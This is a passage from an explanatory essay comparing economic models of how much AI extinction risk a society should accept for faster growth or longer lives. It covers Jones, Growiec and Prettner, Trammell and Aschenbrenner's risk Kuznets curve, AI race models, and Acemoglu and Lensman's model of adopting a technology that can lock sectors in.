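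If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6, the best period of use is zero for every η in the table. Jones says that the two hazard rates are "completely made up", and nobody has the evidence to choose between them. The higher rate cuts the best period from forty years to zero with logarithmic utility, but only from four and a half years to zero with an η of 2, so the uncertainty about the hazard matters less in the second case.

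The stopping rule also implies, oddly, that safety research can increase the total risk. Suppose researchers halve the hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With logarithmic utility, the best period of use lengthens from 40 years to 140, and the total risk rises from 33 percent to 50 percent. With an η of 2, the period lengthens from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk rises from about 4 percent to 5. The total risk rises because society responds to the lower hazard by pursuing much more growth. When η is 2, further safety improvements eventually reduce the total risk, which falls to 2.6 percent at a hazard of 0.1 percent, because by then people are too rich to want much more. A fixed allowance like the government's would prevent the increase, since better safety would then allow more progress at the same total risk.

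### Why infinite wealth justifies so little risk

Jones's second model spreads growth over time and replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Society either accepts that risk and adopts the AI permanently, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. Jones uses the model to find the largest one-time risk at which adoption is still worthwhile.

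When η is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and approaches a ceiling of 7 as consumption grows. Jones discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year, with 1 percent for mortality and 1 percent for time preference after allowing for births. At that rate, utility of 7 for ever would give total welfare of 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall from the ceiling, 1/c, shrinks as people get richer. Its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with the 2 percent annual growth assumed without AI, and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with the 10 percent assumed with AI. Subtracting these from 350 gives welfare of 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

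An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would remove the remaining shortfall of 8.3 and change nothing else. Welfare would then be 350, and the highest acceptable risk would be 7.1 percent. The table gives this cutoff for each of Jones's cases, including those in which AI also halves mortality. Jones uses an η of 1.01 to represent logarithmic utility.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
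|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With an η of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and cites it to support the usual focus on values above 1. This argument judges the parameter by its implications, which is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. It persuades only people who already feel that no amount of wealth could justify a 90 percent chance of extinction.

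### Why longer lives are an exception

Halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9 percent to 29 percent when η is 2, a much larger effect than infinite wealth has. Extra years of life are not subject to diminishing marginal utility because each one adds the whole of u(c). Jones describes gains in survival as "in the same units" as existential risk. For the individual, dying from AI and dying from cancer are the same loss, so only the sum of the two risks matters.

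The size of the effect comes almost entirely from the discount rate. When mortality falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the total discount rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes the same yearly utility worth a third more. A society that gains a third can lose a quarter of the new total and be no worse off. This holds for every η, which is why the cutoffs at 2 and 3 are both slightly above 25 percent.

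Halving mortality is a very large gain, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The result also depends on how one values population size. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. If society gives the future much more weight, this growth dominates the calculation. In the case with infinite consumption, Jones lowers the rate of time preference, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. The cutoff at an η of 2 then rises to 91 percent if AI halves mortality, but falls to 3.1 percent if it doesn't.

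harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that a high enough rate of population growth would make almost any risk acceptable, and that a society which used such a cutoff repeatedly would destroy itself. Making welfare rise less than proportionally with the number of people reduces the problem. In harsimony's example, one version of this change lowers the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 8 percent.

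Jones answers with a case in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population does not grow permanently. Without discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for the longer lives. But the population still ends up twice as large, so the answer only works for someone who agrees that doubling the number of people alive doubles the value of the world. Someone who values the survival of humanity separately from the number of life-years would accept much less risk.

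### What follows for timing

Neither AI model includes a choice of when to take the risk. The first measures AI use in years, but all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the years have no order. In the second, the only options are to adopt the AI now or never. Any conclusion about early versus late risk is therefore an inference from how v rises with income.

Suppose the government holds AI back for twenty years, during which consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the AI becomes no safer or more useful. People are then 49 percent richer. With an η of 2, v has already risen from 6 to 9.4, so about half a year of AI use brings it to 10. The total risk that society accepts falls from 4.4 percent to about 0.5 percent. After a 23-year delay, society would accept no risk. With logarithmic utility, the twenty-year delay shortens the best period of use only from 40 years to 36, and the AI would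 become unattractive only after 200 years of ordinary growth.

The second model gives similar results. The next table shows its cutoffs recalculated for societies that are already richer when they choose between 2 percent and 10 percent growth.

| η and benefit | Cutoff at today's income | At twice today's income | At ten times today's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, growth only | 36% | 34% | 30% |
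| 1.5, growth only | 10% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 2, growth only | 4.9% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 2, growth and halved mortality | 29% | 27% | 25% |

If AI mainly raises consumption and η is well above 1, a risk that seems reasonable today will seem excessive to richer successors. The government's allowance of 1 percent is small enough that people would accept it for some time. If taking the full 1 percent risk produced growth of 10 percent a year and η were 2, people would still want to take it until they were almost five times as rich as today, which takes 78 years at 2 percent growth. If AI mainly saves lives, the cutoff hardly changes as people grow richer, so their growing wealth is no reason to expect them to change their minds.

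A government should not use its risk allowance early merely because its richer successors would cancel it. On the model's assumptions, they would be right to refuse the risk, because they would have more to lose and less to gain. Waiting forgoes the net gain from the years in which AI could have been used, and that gain is small when η is high. In the first model, the best use of AI raises expected welfare by about 12 percent if η is 1, but by only 1.4 percent if η is 2. Rising wealth gives people with a high η the strongest reason to move early, but they also lose little by never using AI.

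The inference also assumes that g/δ stays the same during the delay. If safety research lowers the hazard, g/δ rises, and the AI remains attractive as long as g/δ grows faster than v. At 2 percent consumption growth, v rises by about 2.3 percent a year if η is 2 and by 0.3 percent a year if η is 1. Cutting the hazard by 3 percent a year would be enough in both cases, which is a modest requirement for a young field.

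The ratio may also start low for economic reasons. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production depends on many linked tasks and that growth can't speed up much until AI does nearly all of them. But an AI that is superhuman at a single task, such as software engineering, could already help someone attack a bank or a virology laboratory. The risks may therefore arrive before the large gains. If AI adds only 5 percentage points to growth at first and the hazard is 1 percent, g/δ is 5, which is too low to justify using AI under the stopping rule. However, waiting helps only if society can reach the later, more productive stage without passing through the earlier one.

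### Growth and safety outside the model

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing once society switches the AI off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added 2 percent growth without AI and let the risk build up over time. With an η of 1.01, AI growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, these changes cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. With an η of 2 or 3, they cut it to zero.

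Ordinary growth weakens the case for accepting AI's risk because it already provides some of what AI offers. With an η of 2 and a pure discount rate of 2 percent, the first year of AI in Jones's version brings a gain worth 5 years of today's consumption and an expected loss worth 3. Including ordinary growth reduces the gain to 2, because AI adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10 and the people who receive it will soon be richer anyway. The expected loss rises slightly, to 3.25, because a catastrophe would destroy a richer future.

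This objection seriously weakens the case for running a dangerous AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year. It matters less if the AI raises growth to 30 percent, where Houlden found only modest changes. It doesn't affect the cutoffs in Jones's second model, which already account for 2 percent growth without AI.

Jones's models also omit safety progress. Jones accepts that delaying an AI until its risk is lower may be best, and says that the calculations apply once the risk can't fall any further. Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, for an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause raised welfare only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, delaying growth reduced welfare by more than the extra safety raised it. The largest gain was 3.27 percent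 of the value of the future.

Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results favoured a pause only if η or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had contained an error that excluded better solutions, and that pausing was worthwhile in more cases once the error was corrected. The results therefore don't show that pausing is generally a waste of time. Houlden also assumes that the hazard falls during a pause, although a pause makes AI safer only if someone uses the time for safety research.

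*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on that research is justified in most of the cases it considers. The average justified spending across its simulations is above 8 percent of GDP, even with no weight given to future generations.

### A ceiling that may move

The low cutoffs for an η of 2 or 3 depend on the ceiling on utility staying fixed. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that a person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics or a telephone. New products may therefore raise the highest utility that money can buy, and AI might invent many of them.

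If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 in Jones's second model, with an η of 2 and growth of 10 percent, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 percent to 17 percent. But ordinary research also invents new products, so only the increase due to AI should count. Medicines, the most convincing example, are already partly counted in the model through lower mortality. The objection is still a good reason not to treat 4.9 percent as a precise limit, because nobody knows how much better life at the ceiling could become.

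### A second estimate, with much lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question about an AI that can do all human work. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without such an AI and by up to 40 percent with it, but the AI may have goals that conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies immediately.

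For 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable probability of extinction is 45 percent if η is 1, 0.28 percent if η is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent if η is 2. If η is 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable. As in Jones's results, the acceptable risk falls sharply once η passes 1, but the cutoffs for η above 1 are far lower than Jones's.

Most of that gap comes from how the studies value life, and very little from their assumptions about AI. Jones sets v to 6 to match observed behaviour. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption if η is 1, 430 years if η is 1.5 and 47,000 years if η is 2. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. With v set to 6 and everything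 else unchanged, the cutoffs would be about 16 percent for an η of 1.5 and 8 percent for an η of 2. Their study therefore supports Jones's finding about η, but its very low cutoffs are not good evidence about how much risk people should accept.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an extinction that is certain but delayed. With the same growth and discount rates, their planner would accept the AI if extinction came at least 42 years after its arrival for an η of 1, or 196 years for an η of 1.5. A society with logarithmic utility (η = 1) would thus give up the whole long-run future for a few decades of extreme growth. Much of the reason is the 3 percent annual discount rate, which makes welfare a century from now worth about a twentieth of welfare today.

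### Extinction and individual deaths

All these calculations treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. For a selfish individual, the two are equally bad. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that taking this view seriously could lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner's reason for the difference is that a family or a society can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction.

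One reply is to give future generations more weight by lowering the discount rate. This works when AI only raises consumption, but Jones's results for longer lives show that it can have the opposite effect when AI also reduces mortality. A more direct approach would count the end of humanity as a separate loss, on top of the deaths of the people alive at the time. That loss is hard to quantify, because market behaviour shows what people pay to protect themselves but provides no comparable evidence of what they would pay to protect the species.

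*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Jones's rule can accommodate this if δ stands for the chance of actual harm instead of the chance of wrong goals. A lower δ would then justify longer use, but the answer would depend on η in the same way.

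### Whose attitude to risk counts

The planner in these models acts for everyone and has a single η. In practice, a few people with unusual attitudes to risk may make the decisions about AI. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who may also feel that competition leaves them no choice.

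In the first model, the mismatch could do serious harm. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent, the public has an η of 2, and the person in charge has an η of 1. The public would want to stop after four and a half years, but the person in charge would continue for forty. By the public's utility function, using the AI for forty years would leave expected welfare 22 percent lower than never using it.

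## Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model: accepted risk first rises, then falls

*Existential Risk and Growth* starts from a world that is already dangerous, whereas in Jones's models the danger ends when society stops taking new risks. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses remain a threat even if nobody invents anything else, and people can reduce the threat only by giving something up, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how much a society should give up each year as it gets richer. Unlike Jones's models, theirs shows how the accepted risk changes over time.

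The paper has changed a great deal since Aschenbrenner's first draft in 2019. The model below comes from the December 2024 version.

### The model

Technology, A, determines how much people could consume, and it grows at a rate g whatever anyone does. A planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. Consumption is therefore C = Ax. The yearly hazard rate is

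δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. If technology advances by 1 percent and x stays the same, the hazard rises by α percent. If people give up 1 percent of their consumption, it falls by β percent. (This β has nothing to do with b, the growth rate of benefits.)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α to 1 and β to 2 in their simulation. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles too. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety, x halves. Halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter, which combined with the doubling from technology leaves it at half its old level. Progress therefore raises the hazard by default, but it also gives people the means to lower it without consuming less.

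This works only if β is greater than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. If β were smaller, even a society that put every gain into safety would face a rising hazard, and could survive only by letting consumption shrink toward zero. They also assume β is above 1, so the first sacrifices for safety reduce the hazard more than later ones.

The planner maximises expected welfare with a constant η and a pure discount rate ρ, and gives no special weight to the distant future.

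### When safety becomes worth buying

Suppose people give up 1 percent of this year's consumption. As with the percentage gains considered earlier, this changes welfare by 1 percent of C^(1−η). In return, the hazard falls by β percent, which reduces the chance of losing W, the discounted welfare that the world can expect from this date onward. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

βδW > C^(1−η)

At first, the planner sacrifices no consumption to reduce the hazard, because the hazard is low, the future is worth relatively little, and people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly. Consumption therefore grows at rate g and the hazard at rate αg.

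As technology advances, δ and W both rise. If η is above 1, the right-hand side falls as well. At some date the two sides become equal. From then on, the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep them equal, which is the model's *first-order condition*:

βδW = C^(1−η)

When η is above 1, growth in consumption keeps lowering the right-hand side. Since W does not fall, the hazard must. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air.

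The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is year 75. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set η at 1.5 and both ρ and g at 2 percent. They choose δ̄ so that today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate change. That figure is a convention that nobody has derived from evidence about weapons or AI.

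On these numbers, a dollar of consumption given up today buys protection worth only about 45 cents. By about year 100 it buys a dollar's worth, and people begin to give up consumption for safety. The hazard peaks at about 0.18 percent a year. A century after the peak, people consume only about 30 percent of what they could, but still roughly twice what they consumed at the peak. In the long run, technology grows by 2 percent a year and consumption by 0.8 percent, while the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year.

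The chance that a catastrophe never happens, counted from today, is about 65 percent. At a decline of 0.4 percent a year, the hazard takes about 170 years to halve, so about two thirds of the remaining cumulative risk comes more than a century from now. Less than a tenth comes before the peak.

In the model, it is optimal to sacrifice no consumption today only if today's hazard is low. If full consumption carried a hazard of 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the planner would have started cutting consumption decades ago, and people would now be giving up roughly 40 percent of possible consumption to lower the hazard to about 0.4 percent a year. Someone who thinks AI is that dangerous can't use the rising part of the curve to defend permissive policy.

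The abrupt start is also partly an artefact of the formula, in which the first dollar spent on safety has a limited effect. As a result, the hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede is unappealing. If the first measures were extremely effective, society would spend a little from the beginning, and the hazard could still rise for a time. The long-run decline would be the same.

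### Why survival depends on η

A hazard that falls is not enough for long-run survival. It has to fall fast enough for the area under its curve to be finite. Rearranging the first-order condition shows when it does:

δ = C^(1−η) / (βW)

If η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so W approaches a limit as well. The numerator keeps shrinking at a steady percentage rate as consumption grows, so the hazard does too, and the total risk is finite.

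If η is exactly 1, the numerator is always 1 and utility is the logarithm of consumption, so W grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. With the simulation's other numbers, the hazard in year t is eventually about 1/t. The cumulative hazard between years 1,000 and 2,000 is then about 0.69, which means a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is the same between years 2,000 and 4,000, and in every later period in which t doubles, so the probability of surviving forever is zero.

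If η is below 1, W grows as fast as the numerator, and the hazard settles at a constant level. People get richer without limit, but extra consumption stays valuable enough to justify the same yearly risk.

The table gives the long-run results for the simulation's values of ρ, g, α and β.

| η | Hazard in the long run | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% a year | zero |
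| 1 | falls in proportion to 1/t | zero |
| 1.5 | falls by 0.4% a year | positive |
| 2 | falls by 0.67% a year | positive |

If η is only slightly above 1, survival is possible but not likely. At an η of 1.1, for example, the hazard falls by only about 0.1 percent a year and takes some 700 years to halve, so the total hazard over all time is finite but large.

The discount rate doesn't affect this threshold. A less patient planner waits longer before giving up consumption for safety and accepts more risk in total. But if η is above 1, even a very impatient planner eventually drives the hazard toward zero, because additional consumption stops being worth much.

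### A chosen total compared with a fixed one

In this model, the planner decides each year how much risk is worth accepting, and these yearly risks add up to 35 percent. The government instead fixed its total in advance, at 1 percent. The hazard of 0.1 percent a year would reach that limit in about nine years.

Fixing the total also changes the best timing. In the planner's solution, the welfare gained from the last bit of risk accepted in any year equals W, the future that the risk endangers. With a small fixed allowance for all time, the price of risk comes mainly from its scarcity. The discounted gain from the last unit must then be the same at every date, as in the rule for spreading an allowance over time. This makes the hazard fall at approximately

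ρ + (η − 1) × (growth rate of consumption)

In the planner's solution, the long-run rate of decline is the second term alone. Impatience drops out because delaying a risk that is barely worth taking postpones both the benefit and the loss, and these effects offset each other. When the allowance is scarce, impatience still favours using it early.

With the simulation's numbers, a fixed allowance of 1 percent total risk would mean a hazard of about 0.02 percent a year today, falling by 2 percent a year. People would use 86 percent of the allowance in the first century, while the planner takes only about a third of its total risk in that time. The risk in any given year would still be far smaller under the fixed allowance.

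It would also be very expensive. To get the hazard down to 0.02 percent, people would have to cut consumption immediately to about 43 percent of what is possible and keep it there forever, while all further growth went into safety. An allowance like the government's, which covers only AI and only a limited period, would cost much less. But the calculation shows why a tight allowance covering all dangers for all time is hard to keep once some of the danger exists.

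### Why faster growth can reduce the total

If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster growth shortens the time at each level. It may bring more hazardous levels sooner, but the world would have had to pass through them anyway.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a sudden ten-year leap in technology today. The hazard rises from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year, so the leap looks dangerous to anyone alive at the time. But the world skips ten years of exposure, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival from 65 to about 65.7 percent. A lasting acceleration also leads people to spend more on safety before the extra wealth arrives, because those who expect a richer future have more to lose.

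Stopping growth has the opposite effect. If technology stayed at today's level and people kept consuming as much as they could, the hazard would remain at 0.1 percent a year and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, since the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

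Unlike a lasting acceleration, a temporary boom, in which output rises above its usual path for a few years and then falls back, doesn't get people past the dangerous levels any sooner. Such a boom only adds risk before the switching date, but slightly reduces it afterward because richer people spend more on safety while the boom lasts.

The argument also requires safety to keep pace with technology. Suppose the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the cumulative hazard is infinite, so the faster growth reduces the chance of survival to zero.

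AI could resemble this second case. More computing power and more engineers speed up AI development, but learning to control the resulting systems may require slow experiments or time for regulators to learn. The result that faster growth is safer applies when everything advances together, including the ability to control AI, so it does not support speeding up AI capabilities alone.

### When the danger comes from the advance itself

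The risk discussed so far is state risk, which depends on the current level of technology. Much of the worry about AI concerns transition risk, which comes from advancing technology. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as examples building an AI with unknown but immediate effects and working at a frontier virology laboratory.

To include this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the yearly advance in technology raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, making two advances in the same year is as risky as making them in successive years. Without any policy response, the speed of progress then has no effect on total risk, as in Jones's models, including the roulette model. Faster progress increases total risk if ζ is above 1, because advances made together are then more dangerous, and reduces it if ζ is below 1.

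When the risk comes from progress itself, stopping progress completely is the safest course because it eliminates the risk. State risk gives the opposite result, so the case for or against halting AI development depends heavily on which kind of risk is larger.

Policy can still make faster progress safer. When several risky advances happen at once, a year of caution covers all of them, so the planner chooses more caution. Once society is already making sacrifices, a brief acceleration reduces total risk as long as ζ is below

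1 + β/(η − 1)

which is 5 on the simulation's values of β and η. That is a generous limit, but there are two reasons not to rely on it for AI. Before the sacrifices begin, the limit is only 1, and the simulation puts today about 25 years before that date. The higher limit also assumes that one safety effort protects against every advance made in the same year. This is plausible for monitoring sewage for new viruses, which works however many laboratories are active. It fails for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. AI safety includes both kinds of work: a better training method can help every developer, but somebody has to test each new model separately.

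The December 2025 version focuses on state risk and transition risk. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter from 2PM, they explain that this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, but that it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

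An example with invented numbers shows how such a rate arises. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year. Transition risk is also 0.1 percent a year when technology grows by 2 percent a year, and it quadruples whenever the growth rate doubles. The table shows the cumulative hazard while technology doubles once.

| Growth rate | Years to double | From state risk | From transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
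| 1% | 69 | 6.9% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 35 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 4% | 17 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 7 | 0.7% | 17.3% | 18.0% |

The safest growth rate is 2 percent. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but beyond it, faster growth makes them less safe. For 10 percent growth to be the safest rate, state risk would have to be 2.5 percent a year, 25 times as high as in the example. Some state risk is therefore a good argument against stopping all progress forever, but it doesn't justify the growth rates that people hope to get from AI. Justifying those rates would require estimates of both kinds of risk and of how quickly transition risk rises with the growth rate.

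### How the paper changed

In the first draft, from September 2019, Aschenbrenner divides scientists and workers between consumption goods and safety goods. The hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety, and population growth drives economic growth. With η at 1.5 and a hazard of about 0.1 percent today, the chance of long-run survival is 19.3 percent. If the population grows at 2 percent instead of 1 percent for thirty years, that chance rises to 20.8 percent, although the hazard is higher at first and stays higher for centuries.

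That draft also considers a worse case, in which danger grows with the size of the economy faster than research can produce safety, making a catastrophe certain whatever society does. Aschenbrenner thought the available evidence could not rule this out. A 2020 draft still used Aschenbrenner's model of directed research and reached the same main conclusion, that risk rises and then falls.

By 2024 Trammell had joined as co-author, and the model had become much simpler. Technology now grows by itself, population plays no part, and a single choice, x, replaces the division of scientists and workers. The hazard depends directly on technology. Catastrophe is now certain only when β is no greater than α, a case the model excludes by assumption.

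The 2019 and 2024 simulations use the same η and the same current hazard, but the chance of survival is 19 percent in the first and 65 percent in the second. They differ in how high the hazard climbs and how slowly it falls over the following centuries. Since nobody can observe either, we can be more confident that the hazard rises and then falls than in any particular survival figure.

The latest change is in emphasis. In a 2024 working paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell presented acceleration as typically reducing the risk of catastrophe. The later idea of a risk-minimising growth rate is still a reason to avoid stagnation, but it allows that growth can also be too fast.

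### Objections to the falling half of the curve

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad argued this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*. *High risk, low reward* calls the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the opposing view, and criticizes Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft.

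One of Thorstad's objections is that the draft makes consumption the source of danger. That suits climate change, where burning more fuel does the damage, but people who worry about AI or engineered pandemics mostly fear the technology. A society could consume modestly and still build a dangerous AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are largely right on this point, because the hazard now rises with technology even when x stays the same.

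Thorstad also objects that safety technology can itself be dangerous, and this objection is harder to answer. A system for deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but someone could also use it to steer an asteroid toward us, and some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it for that reason. The newer model has no separate safety technology, so the objection no longer applies in its original form. But a similar objection applies to the assumption that β exceeds α, which guarantees that every advance lets people become safer without consuming less than before. Nobody has shown that this is true for AI, where it would mean that a society with more powerful systems can always make itself safer than it was without them, at no loss of living standards.

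The two exponents might also change over time. Safety measures could be weak today and strong once the technology matures, or the reverse. An appendix to the December 2024 text contains more general results that don't need the exact formula, so the argument depends less on constant exponents. These results can't show which technologies will arrive first or how dangerous they will be.

The most serious objection is that the model assumes a single planner. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, so each country would like others to make the sacrifices it requires. If five equally large blocs set policy separately, each bears the full sacrifice for its own caution but receives only a fifth of the benefit. If W stays about the same, the sacrifices in the simulation then begin about fifty years later than under a single planner, and the hazard peaks at about 0.5 percent a year, almost three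 times as high. A single planner would also have no reason to build nuclear weapons, since there would be nobody to deter.

Aschenbrenner accepted in his 2019 draft that real societies probably don't spend the optimal amount on safety, but he defended the assumption that they do as a picture of what good institutions could achieve with an impatient public. In the 2024 text, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can weaken or reverse the link between growth and safety, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal. They maintain that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Their own example with a fixed safety timetable shows that such a failure could outweigh them.

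Greater wealth may not reduce risk when AI companies compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that choose between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Greater wealth can therefore make such a race safer or more dangerous, whereas it eventually lowers the hazard for a planner with an η above 1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

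## Acemoglu and Lensman's model: faster growth as a reason for slower adoption

Growth can be dangerous in a race because companies have bad incentives, but it can also be a reason for caution when a single well-meaning planner is in charge. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that does more damage as it becomes more capable. They find that, in some cases, the faster such a technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it. With a fixed risk allowance, by contrast, faster consumption growth favours taking risks early because it raises the break-even growth rate.

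### Sectors that may be unable to turn back

The economy in the model has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology's output grows faster, but the technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, a disaster occurs at a random date. From then on, every sector that uses the technology causes yearly damage equal to d times its output.

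After a disaster, a sector returns to the old technology unless it is locked in, which happens with probability p. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even once it is clear that they harm learning. In the main case d is at least 1, so a locked-in sector destroys at least as much as it produces. (Acemoglu and Lensman write δ for d and η for p.)

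Society starts with a probability μ that the technology is dangerous, and lowers μ with each year that passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate λ of 5 percent a year. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8 percent after twenty years and 3 percent after forty. Society learns about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

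Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and gₒ and gₙ the growth rates of those outputs. The sector should use the new technology if

N − O > μλp × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left-hand side is this year's extra output. On the right, μλp is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and locks the sector in. The brackets contain the loss from being locked in, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the amount by which damage exceeds new output, added up over all future years.

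Sectors where the technology would do little damage pass this test first, and the others follow as μ falls. The damage that society can tolerate in a sector rises roughly in line with 1/μ, which grows faster and faster, so adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. This acceleration depends on sectors differing in potential damage. When they differ instead in how much they gain from the technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), learning tends to make adoption quick at first and slower later.

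### Why growth adds to the loss

Suppose a sector produces 1 with the old technology and 1.5 with the new one, and its damage after a disaster would be three times its output with the new technology. Society now puts μ at 5 percent. As in the paper's example, λ is 5 percent, p is one half, the discount rate ρ is 4 percent, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The yearly chance of being locked in is then 0.125 percent.

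If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the lost old output is worth 1/0.02 = 50 and the excess damage 3/0.014 = 214, for a total loss of 264. Multiplying by 0.125 percent gives an expected loss of 0.33 a year. The gain is 0.5, so the sector should adopt. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, the excess damage is worth 3/0.002 = 1,500 and the expected loss rises to 1.94. The sector should then wait, even though this year's gain and the chance of disaster are unchanged.

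Growth increases the damage because a locked-in sector keeps using a technology that becomes more powerful every year. It increases the loss from waiting by less, because the technology improves whether or not the sector uses it. A sector that waits a year loses only that year's gain and can then adopt the same technology as everyone else. When growth is close to the discount rate, the years spent waiting also account for only a small share of the new technology's total discounted output. The first forty years make up 43 percent of that output if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but only 8 percent if it grows by 3.8 percent.

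Faster growth also widens the output gap between the two technologies, which favours adoption. The table shows the combined effect in the paper's example, where the technologies start equally productive and d ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors. The percentages come from applying the adoption condition year by year.

| Year | Share of sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Share of sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
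|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

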